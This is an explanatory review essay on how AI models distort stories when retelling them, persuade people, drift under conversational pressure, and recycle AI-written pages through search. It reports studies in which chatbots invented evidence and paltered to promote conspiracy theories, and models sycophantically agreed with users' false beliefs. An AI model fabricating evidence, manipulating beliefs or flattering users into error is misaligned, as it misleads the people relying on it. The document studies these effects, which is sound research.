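The tests of credibility used the sweetener texts. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for "credible" rose after retelling, from 3.78 to 4.42 for a cautious text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. Readers were also more willing to share the retold versions, by a full point for the cautious text, but no more willing to use sweeteners themselves.

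Ghafouri and Ferrara measured trust and recall on different texts, so their results don't show that retelling makes people trust a text more while learning less from it. The originals were also deliberately odd. One contained the phrase "some scattered observations might suggest", and another called its claims "beyond question". Almost any plain rewrite would seem more credible than either. Still, when a chain of retellings turns a wild claim into calm, moderate prose, it removes one of the signs that might have made a reader doubt the claim.

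### Which parts of a story get through

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested what a model keeps when it shortens a text. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten material from five earlier experiments with people, running five chains of three steps for each experiment.

ChatGPT kept more negative events than positive ones, and more about people's relationships than about the weather or a missed lecture. It also favoured details that matched gender stereotypes. In a report about a running shoe, the warning that its strap could cause sprained ankles was more likely to survive than the remark that its fabric might smell. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, points out that people show many of the same biases. Acerbi and Stubbersfield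 think that the model learned them from human writing, and add that a human editor might not choose any better.

One of their results bears directly on the idea that models complete stories. In one text, a traveller sees a man "taking an old woman's bag", which could mean that he is helping her or robbing her. When ChatGPT retold the texts, it resolved most such ambiguities negatively.

Gemini's retellings look less dramatic. A post in capital letters about a new job started at 6.75 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity and ended at 3.65. Angry and anxious posts usually still read as angry or anxious, but only 4% of posts that expressed disgust still read that way. The final rewrite for human readers changed the angry and anxious posts more than the whole chain before it did. The share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and most of the others sounded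 hopeful.

ChatGPT in 2023 and Gemini three years later received different texts and instructions, so the contrast doesn't prove that models have changed. A model can also keep a frightening fact while dropping the frightened tone. Still, the Gemini results count against a crude version of the first premise, in which models always pick the more exciting account.

There is some evidence that persuasive material has an advantage when models retell it. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote texts with four arguments each, about housing rules and about a controversial campus speaker. Two arguments in each text were strong, meaning likely to occur to people and to seem relevant, and two were weaker but valid. After 100 retellings, the strong arguments retained 25% of their key terms and the weak ones 14%. Arguments for and against the proposals did about equally well, so the difference was not due to political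 slant. The advantage mostly disappeared when each argument went through a chain alone. It seems to have arisen because models that had to cut something from a text with several arguments cut the less obvious ones.

Conflicting views also lost their attribution in the retellings. Another text set out three views on data privacy, with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". By the end, fewer than one of the three views remained on average, judged by keywords. The models tended to present the dispute as a list of trade-offs or pillars. Such a list may be fair to every side, but readers can no longer tell from it that anyone disagrees.

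### How much depends on the instruction

Some of this loss comes from the instructions. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for "the important parts", and Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked for a shorter story, so the models had to leave things out. The instruction did not require Gemini to drop the hedges first, but a different one could have produced a survival rate much higher than 34%.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) presses this objection against a large body of research that uses groups of models to simulate human society. One of its test cases is an earlier telephone game with 15 AI agents, whose instructions told them to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the researchers repeated the game without those words, the meaning drifted significantly faster. In a third version they told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible, and the statistical test could not separate its drift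 from the neutral version's. (The p-value was 0.079, so a modest difference may well exist.)

An experimenter can therefore make a chain look more or less accurate by changing a phrase in the instruction. This is still a concern for everyday use, because the drift was faster under the neutral instruction, and someone who asks a chatbot to "summarise this" has not asked for accuracy either. Similarly, Perez and colleagues found that the pull towards an attractor was weakest when they told models to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they told them to continue it.

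Repeated translation can distort a text even when models are told to preserve all of its meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave small models that instruction and had them translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was that a bus received a $50,000 fine because of a falling rock. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. Like the 40% in the library story, the number survived, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

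The language made a large difference. When Llama 3.1 8B retold news texts, factual accuracy fell about four and a half times as steeply through Thai as through French, where the loss was small. The damage was reduced by a more detailed prompt, which forbade the model to add, omit or change anything, and by a lower temperature, which makes the choice of words less random. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy through French slipped a little in the first two rounds and then held steady. Mohamed and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion weights, far smaller than today's leading ones, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

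The role a prompt assigns to a model can affect accuracy as much as an explicit demand for it. Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o rewrite ten news stories 30 times over in each of 21 roles. At each step, another model checked whether the text still gave the right answers to ten factual questions. When GPT-4o wrote as a young parent, an average of 5.5 of the ten answers were missing or wrong. When it wrote as a neutral news agency, an investigative journalist or a medical expert, fewer than two were. The losses also varied by story. Across all roles, a crime report lost 4.2 answers on average, while one of the education stories lost fewer than one.

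Maurya and colleagues call an average loss of more than one answer a "lie" and more than three "propaganda". These labels are misleading because the score does not distinguish omitted facts from false ones, so a short, accurate rewrite could count as propaganda. The comparison between roles is more useful because it suggests that models can preserve most of a news story through 30 rewrites when the prompt sets them a professional standard.

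### The first few retellings

Few news stories pass through a hundred models in a row. The final texts in these experiments show how stories end up if nothing interrupts the drift, but the early retellings are a better guide to what a typical reader sees. Much of the damage happens in those early steps. In the library chains, half of the hedges and claims were gone after one retelling, and half of the quotes and percentages within three. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also found that most of the change came in the first step, after which ChatGPT's version of the story stayed fairly stable.

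If a story passed from a news site to a second site and then to a chatbot, and the model at each of these three steps received an instruction like Gemini's, the final version would probably still name Riverside and the $4.7 million but would have lost most of its hedges. It might also no longer attribute the warning about costs to Tran. Two such articles would then look like separate assessments of the project, although both went back to one councilman's argument. The same dependence between sources made the German minister's extra name so convincing, but here nobody would need to invent anything.

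Each model in the chains receives only the previous version, while a chatbot with web search may find the original report or new reporting as well as the retellings. If it opened the first article about the libraries, it could restore Tran's name and move the 40% back to the parks project.

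## How AI answers change what people believe

The second premise of the argument is that people believe and publish what models write. This matters because a story that has lost its hedges and sources does little damage if nobody reads it or if its readers don't believe it. The evidence that people believe what models write is much stronger than the evidence that they publish it.

### How many people get news from AI

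The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its latest annual study of news habits. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of that study, reports that 10% of respondents use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is highest among the youngest adults (17%) and people who follow the news most intensively (18%). Press Gazette points out that use is not rising in Britain or the United States.

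Estimates of how many Americans use AI for political information depend on the question asked. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll in which 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. A few weeks later, the Pew Research Center found that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

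Across the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. If those figures are right, more than half of users do not often see the page behind the answer. When they don't see it, they have no chance to notice that a model has dropped a councilman's name or moved a figure from one project to another. Total exposure is higher than 9%, because that figure leaves out people who only read the AI summary above their search results. Among chatbot users, 44% trust the news they get from AI, compared with 17% of non-users.

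### Arguing for and against a conspiracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a model can persuade people to believe something false. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. The conversations typically took five to ten minutes, and participants rated their belief again immediately afterwards. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

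The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had further trained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the standard model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared four newer models with their normal safeguards. In every experiment except the third, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence.

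| Model | Belief change, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When GPT-4o was not required to be accurate, falsehood and truth were about equally persuasive on average. In the first experiment, though, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The misleading chatbot moved more people than the other one did, but by smaller amounts.

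When instructed to promote a theory, the fourth new model, GPT-5.2, argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its misleading effect by about two-thirds and left its debunking effect roughly unchanged. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o started to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it argued for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's.

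AI models can also strengthen people's belief in conspiracies with mostly accurate claims, and this effect matters most for the argument about narratives. In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of the claims in favour of a conspiracy were accurate. In the quarter of these conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A model might select suggestive facts, leave out the context and put two true claims side by side so that they seem to prove a third. Hu's feeds misled models in much the same way.

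The results do not show how often chatbots mislead people in practice. The models were instructed to persuade, and in most cases were allowed to lie. The participants had also picked theories they already half believed, so they were probably easier to persuade than committed believers or sceptics would have been.

### Corrections, and what people would post

After a misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below. One participant rated the idea that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control behaviour at 49 before the conversation, 99 after it and 10 after the correction.

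The new beliefs were easy to reverse, at least when the correction came within minutes and its source had the whole transcript. In ordinary life, users don't get a list of the false things a chatbot told them an hour ago. Someone who reads a correction a month later, on a page that doesn't mention the conversation, may not connect it to what the chatbot said.

The fourth experiment also looked at what people would publish. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the share of people ready to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share ready to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory did much less. The share ready to post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical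 significance, and by about 4 with Gemini. (With GPT-5.2, which usually argued the other way, it fell by 20.8.)

People's reluctance to post doubtful claims weakens the feedback loop, because a false belief that nobody writes about adds no pages to the web. If a model misleads a hundred people and only a handful of them write about it, the claim gains few new pages this way, even though all hundred may now be more confident of something untrue. Going by the mock posts, a model that corrects a hundred people would lead to about 24 fewer posts in favour of the theory and 22 more against it, and those extra posts could also reach later models. When some chatbots mislead people and others correct them, the reluctance to post doubtful claims favours the correction.

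Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. That seems plausible for chemtrails, but less so for claims that don't sound like conspiracies. Someone who posts that a library project could run 40% over budget risks little embarrassment, and readers in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study were more willing to share texts about sweeteners after a model had retold the texts a hundred times.

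The size of the gap is also uncertain. When the model followed instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did. Costello and colleagues also report a ratio of 28 for the whole sample, but that includes the conversations in which GPT-5.2 refused to mislead. A rise of nearly nine points is small next to a fall of 24, but it would still matter if it were real and widespread.

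A chatbot's answer can also be published without anyone believing it, as when a site owner pastes it into an article without forming an opinion about it, or a site publishes it automatically. The experiment therefore makes it less likely that the loop runs mainly through people who have been persuaded, but it doesn't rule out answers passing directly from models to web pages.

### Persuasion and accuracy

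Costello's models used false claims largely because their instructions allowed it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined how accuracy changes when people simply try to make a model more persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

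Overall, 81% of the claims passed as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too:

- A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points and one from August 2024 by 8.6. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.
- An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence made models 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
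- A second program picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least twelve candidates. For open models this added 2.3 points of persuasion and took away 2.2 points of accuracy.

Training models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them noticeably more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When they told one model to use made-up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, did predict persuasion, with each extra claim associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. The false claims may arise because a model that has to produce 25 facts rather than 10 in nine minutes runs out of solid ones, though the study did not test that explanation.

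Storytelling was one of the eight strategies that the researchers assigned to the models, and it persuaded people less than presenting many apparent facts and pieces of evidence. This result fits poorly with a theory centred on narratives. A model that favours narratives could still do harm through its choice of which facts to present. But developers who reward persuasion can expect inaccurate answers whether or not their models favour stories.

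Opinions on policy also differ from beliefs about facts. A person can support a tax for good reasons after hearing bad ones. A 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10. The short summaries above search results are more like the 200-word message.

### Why repetition makes a claim seem true

A feedback loop can also influence people through repetition alone. If a claim spreads to more pages and answers, readers will see it more often, and people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of trivia statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of a second list, which mixes repeated statements with new ones, and they give the repeated statements higher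 ratings.

The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement more believable is fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. A second reading is easier than the first, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. This habit is often reasonable, since true statements tend to come up more often than any particular falsehood, but it misleads them when the ease comes from repetition alone. Another explanation is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so the statement seems to fit what the person already knows. This second explanation would matter for AI-written text because it suggests that repeating a claim in different words could have the same effect, as long as the meaning stayed the same.

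In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small but dependable effect. Earlier studies had found the effect even in people with the relevant knowledge, and *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* lists cases where it appeared after gaps of weeks or months. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that truth ratings rose with the number of repetitions.

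When people have some means of judging a claim, its truth still affects their belief more than its familiarity does. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, repetition raised accuracy ratings by about 3 points, whereas true statements scored about 33 points higher than false ones. Ye and colleagues also note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. Repetition should most help false but unremarkable claims about obscure subjects, because readers have no other way to judge them.

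When five articles repeat a claim from one source, a reader can see the claim five times without gaining any evidence beyond the first article. Anyone who reads two of them and then gets the same claim from a chatbot may feel that it has been confirmed. Labels can prevent this if they are blunt enough. Ye and colleagues cite work in which labelling a statement "false" eliminated the effect, while labelling it "disputed" did little.

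### Feedback inside one conversation

Each time a chatbot writes a reply, it usually receives the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. The conversation is therefore already a private feedback loop, even without a website, search engine or new round of training.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, can reinforce false beliefs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, give the example of a user who asks for the capital of France and adds, "I think the answer is London." If the model agrees, the user becomes more confident and may base the next question on the mistake. The model's context then contains two statements that support London, one from the user and one from the model.

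Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to write in a warmer, more sympathetic style and compared them with the originals. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on plain questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. Models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process alone did not cause the extra errors. Developers who make their products friendlier may unintentionally make them agree with users more.

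AI models sometimes accept claims they had earlier identified as false when someone casually mentions them as if they were true, according to a researcher's account in The Laconia Daily Sun. In the tests, models first produced true and false statements about a film or book and then tried to verify them in a separate conversation. Next, the researchers brought up the false statements with openings such as "For me, I really love the scene where".

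*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes research in which seven models were exposed to repeated false statements over many turns of conversation. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. All seven did worse on obscure topics, presumably because their training had given them less information to counter the user's claim.

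In the same study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected their errors every time they were given a second opportunity. All seven models tested are now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current products. The correction also depends on the user asking again, and people who have just been told they are right have little reason to do so.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's stated positions change as it takes in more text. They asked a model a question, had it debate another model or read a long text, and then asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer risky requests, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade it with factual information, GPT-5 changed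 72.7% of its answers.

Reading had a smaller effect. Models answered 51 survey questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%, generally towards the politics of the text. When models searched for material themselves, they changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of their answers, perhaps because they read short excerpts instead of whole books.

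Geng and colleagues then blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question, but the shifts did not consistently shrink. This suggests that a text's general framing influenced the models more than any particular facts in it, which would fit the idea that models respond to a connected account. However, the method for finding relevant sentences was crude and may have left important ones in place.

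The model did not get a factual answer wrong on any of the questions. A change of position on a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument might be quite reasonable, and a model can also answer the same question differently on two occasions for no reason. The study shows that text within a conversation affects later answers, but not that a person and a model can talk each other into a false belief. In Costello's chemtrails conversation, the participant's comments became bolder as the model supplied more invented evidence, which looks like an example of this, but that model had instructions to persuade.

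### Changes that last

Conversations with AI can also reduce false beliefs, even about recent events. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who held conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, some of them discussed their theory with a model that tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, relative to people who discussed an unrelated topic with the model. A static list of the known facts reduced belief less than the conversation did.

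Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker at the time, so the model had few facts to offer. It spent more time than in its conversations about older conspiracy theories on what nobody yet knew and on the difference between an unanswered question and evidence of a plot. Models in Hu's tests often failed to make that distinction when they read a suggestive feed, but this model had instructions to reduce belief in a conspiracy and explained it to the user.

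Such conversations can work even when people have no special trust in AI. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* found that chatbots succeeded despite being recognisable as AI. But distrust can make them less effective. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased.

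Most of these effects were measured minutes after a conversation, and the few later measurements are mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, a second gunman was found near Trump. Participants who had talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about it. A month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations made no detectable difference to beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower. Because both follow-ups covered new events, they tested whether scepticism carried over but didn't measure whether the original belief remained weaker.

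Hackenburg and colleagues did measure opinions on the original issues again. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four. That is substantial for a nine-minute conversation, but the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such demanding discussions on their own. The Reuters Institute found that 42% of people who already use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, but its survey did not record how long they continue.

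## How AI-written text returns through search

The third premise is that published AI-written text returns to models through search, and that they use it in new answers.

### From one article to the next

Suppose a council announces that a bridge will close in June, and the local newspaper prints "May" by mistake. A website owner has a chatbot rewrite the report and publishes the result. A search company's crawler fetches the new page and adds it to the index, the store of pages that the search system can look up. Later, somebody asks a chatbot when the bridge will close. The search system finds matching pages, ranks them and passes the top few to the model, which answers "May". If another site publishes that answer, the index gains one more page with the wrong month.

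*From Relevance to Utility* (Liang, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes a change in who or what search engines rank pages for. They used to rank pages for a person, who scanned the list and decided what to open. Now they often rank pages for a model, which writes a single answer from a limited set of documents, so the quality of that set limits the quality of the answer. A person looking at ten links might skip a site that looks shoddy and automated, but a chatbot user usually sees only the answer.

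Any of these steps can stop the error. The search system might rank the council's announcement first, or the model might detect that the months conflict. But the better source has to be available. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that websites that block Google's AI crawler are significantly less likely to appear as sources in AI search than in ordinary results. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research in which reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers more often than sites with misinformation did. These findings suggest that some of the best corrections never reach the model.

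### AI-written pages among the sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos also measured how many of the sources cited in AI answers are AI-written. They put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed about 16% of the pages as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true shares are probably higher, because Pangram missed 31% of a test set of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text.

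Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* gives much higher figures for ChatGPT, with 38.9% of its references classed as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Graphite is a marketing company, and most of its questions asked for comparisons of products, businesses or places, which companies have a commercial reason to write about. It also used a different detector and counted pages of mixed authorship as AI-written. On its more general questions, the January figure was 20.6%, so the share clearly depends on what people ask. None of these figures measures error, since an AI-written page can be accurate.

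### Do search systems prefer AI-written text?

Search systems often use a neural retriever, a program that converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that contained human-written passages and AI-written versions with the same meaning. Five retrievers had been trained on large sets of questions paired with passages labelled as relevant, and each of these favoured the AI-written versions in all 14 collections, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences.

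The preference was usually moderate. Huang and colleagues measured each kind of passage's share of the top five results, giving higher places more weight. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search questions, the retriever DRAGON gave AI-written passages about 54% and human-written ones 46%. The widest gap for any of the five retrievers was about 67% to 33%.

Retrievers' preference for AI-written text seems to come from training on relevance labels. Before such training, a retriever called SimCSE gave human-written passages about 69% of the weighted top places on MS MARCO. Afterwards, AI-written passages led slightly, with 53%. Huang and colleagues found that the passages labelled as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection, meaning that a language model can predict their wording more easily. AI-written text is also fluent in this sense, so a retriever that learns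 to rank fluent passages higher will rank AI-written ones higher too. However, the correlation between fluency and retrieval scores was tiny (about 0.02 to 0.03), so this kind of fluency can explain only a small part of the ranking.

Fluency is also different from narrativity. Instructions for descaling a kettle, for example, can be very predictable without telling a story. AI-written pages could therefore have an advantage in search even if models had no tendency to favour narratives.

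Search companies can reduce this advantage. Huang and colleagues did so by balancing the training examples and by removing the part of a retriever's representation that tracks such surface features. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) describes earlier research which found that keyword search, which matches the words themselves, has no consistent preference. Commercial search engines also factor in a site's authority and a page's freshness, so the results from test collections may not apply to them.

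### When generated pages accumulate

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated how AI-written text returns through search. They started with a collection of human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four test sets. Five models answered the questions, and the researchers added the answers to the collection after removing phrases that might reveal an AI author. The models then answered the same questions again using documents retrieved from the enlarged collection. The cycle ran for ten rounds.

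After the first round, AI-written documents made up between 20% and 58% of the top five search results under BM25, a standard keyword method, and more than 80% under one neural retriever. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results in every test set.

The experiment's design makes the second figure less surprising. Five models each added an answer in every round, so about 50 AI-written documents had accumulated for each question, and nobody had added any new human writing. Each of those documents also addressed the exact question, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the retrievers may have ranked them highly because they were relevant.

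The models' share of correct answers stayed about the same through all ten rounds, but the individual answers became fixed. By the tenth round, the top five documents almost always contained the right answer when a model answered correctly, and almost never did when it answered incorrectly. Between one late round and the next, fewer than 1% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The loop made existing errors harder to correct because human-written documents with the right answer ranked below new documents that repeated the wrong one.

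The same team's follow-up, *Breaking the Spiral* (2026), links this build-up of inaccurate documents to lasting failures on particular questions and proposes a way to train retrieval systems to return more balanced results, according to Yi Liu's *When Generated Information Returns* (2026).

The models in *Spiral of Silence* are now old, but *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer ones. For each of 1,000 questions, the researchers collected ten pages from Google's results and added up to 20 AI-written pages, one at a time. By the end, AI-written pages made up 67% of the pool and about 80% of the top ten results. The share of correct answers again held up, staying at about 68% with keyword ranking and rising from 68% to 70% when a language model ranked the pages.

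The AI-written pages in this test were correct more often than the originals (67% compared with 52%). GPT-5-nano had written each one by combining several of the Google pages. A system that ranked pages only by how good their answers were would also have favoured the AI-written pages.

Yu and colleagues also tested pages in which a model had deliberately replaced names and numbers with false ones. Almost none of these reached the top ten when a language model did the ranking. With keyword ranking they took 19% of the places, but the answering model hardly ever cited them. This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-5-nano wrote the false pages without access to the originals, and the ranking model may have ranked them low simply for fitting the questions poorly. A page that faithfully copies a newspaper report, including one wrong month, would look much more like the pages that did well.

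Repeated retrieval can also turn a chance variation into a standard answer. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) expanded a model's answers into articles and gave them back to the same model as search results. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. When asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, GPT-5.2 at first named xQc in half of its answers and Ninja in many. After five rounds, each replacing one original source with an AI-written article, every answer included xQc and none included Ninja. In nine separate runs of this question, the names that remained were different each time.

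Druck and Smith, who work for Graphite, found that the models cited articles based on the models' own answers more often than other sources, even after allowing for differences in quality. When the researchers added no such articles, the answers stayed varied. But they left out questions with one correct answer and added no new outside pages. Their results show that answers can converge on something arbitrary, but they did not measure how often answers converge on false claims.

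### Ten pages, one witness

Many pages repeating a claim can also make it look better supported than it is. Suppose ten websites publish AI rewrites of the newspaper's report about the bridge. A search system that counts pages will find ten supporting May and one, the council's announcement, supporting June. But the ten pages all come from one report, so they are only one independent source.

If a report like the newspaper's is four times as likely to appear when its claim is true as when it is false, a reader who starts at even odds should then put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. If ten reporters had each checked the date independently, the reader could multiply the odds by four ten times, which gives more than a million to one. Ten rewrites of the newspaper's report leave the odds at 4 to 1, because the websites would have published them whether or not the newspaper was right.

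A page can also depend only partly on others. If one website owner phones the council before publishing a rewrite, that page adds some evidence. In Yu's experiment, the final pool held 30 pages for each question, but the 20 AI-written ones only recombined the other ten. To discount copies, a search system would need to identify which text derives from which, and paraphrasing hides this.

### Do models treat repetition as evidence?

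The illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement seem truer, also appears in some models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four small models act as social media users. Each model saw five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones for truth from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated this with 100 statements, and also asked for ratings of importance, interest and sentiment.

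| Model | Change in truth rating after repetition | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings. It raised all of Qwen's ratings, especially importance, which suggests a general effect of familiarity. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier found an effect specific to truth in an older OpenAI model, but GPT-5-nano showed no such effect.

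Gemma's ratings rose most for the statements it had initially rated lowest. According to the line Bouleimen and colleagues fitted to the results, a statement first rated 2 would gain about 1.6 points from repetition, while one first rated 6 would gain only about 0.1. If larger models behaved like this, doubtful claims would gain more from repetition than well-established ones.

However, the experiment tested repetition of identical wording, whereas ten web pages also appear to be ten separate sources. Even a model with no bias towards familiar statements could be misled about the bridge if it inferred that ten publications were unlikely to make the same mistake. That inference would be sound if the publications were independent.

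### Repeating an error without endorsing it

Yi Liu tested what happens when AI-written articles return to models that still receive outside reports. Liu took twelve facts and made a false version of each by changing one detail. One false version moved a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars from Washington to Houston, and another changed the musician Carlos Santana's birth year from 1947 to 1948. Liu ran the test separately on Kimi-K2.6 and the "Flash" versions of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Qwen3.8. In every round, two copies of the model wrote a short article for a general audience.

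Each copy received twelve pieces of material. Six gave the false version of the fact, two gave the correct version, two provided background, and Liu varied the last two. After two shared rounds, each series split into two branches for rounds three to five. In one branch, the last two pieces were the two articles from the previous round. In the other, they were outside material of matched length, three-quarters of which gave the false version. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing some outside reports with AI-written articles.

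Each branch produced 96 articles in the final round:

| What the article did | With outside material | With returned articles | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.3 (2.1 to 13.5) |
| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.2 (−4.2 to 11.5) |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 | −8.3 (−22.9 to 6.3) |
| Explicitly rejected it | 15 | 18 | +3.1 (−3.1 to 10.4) |
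| Endorsed the correct version | 25 | 22 | −3.1 (−9.4 to 3.1) |

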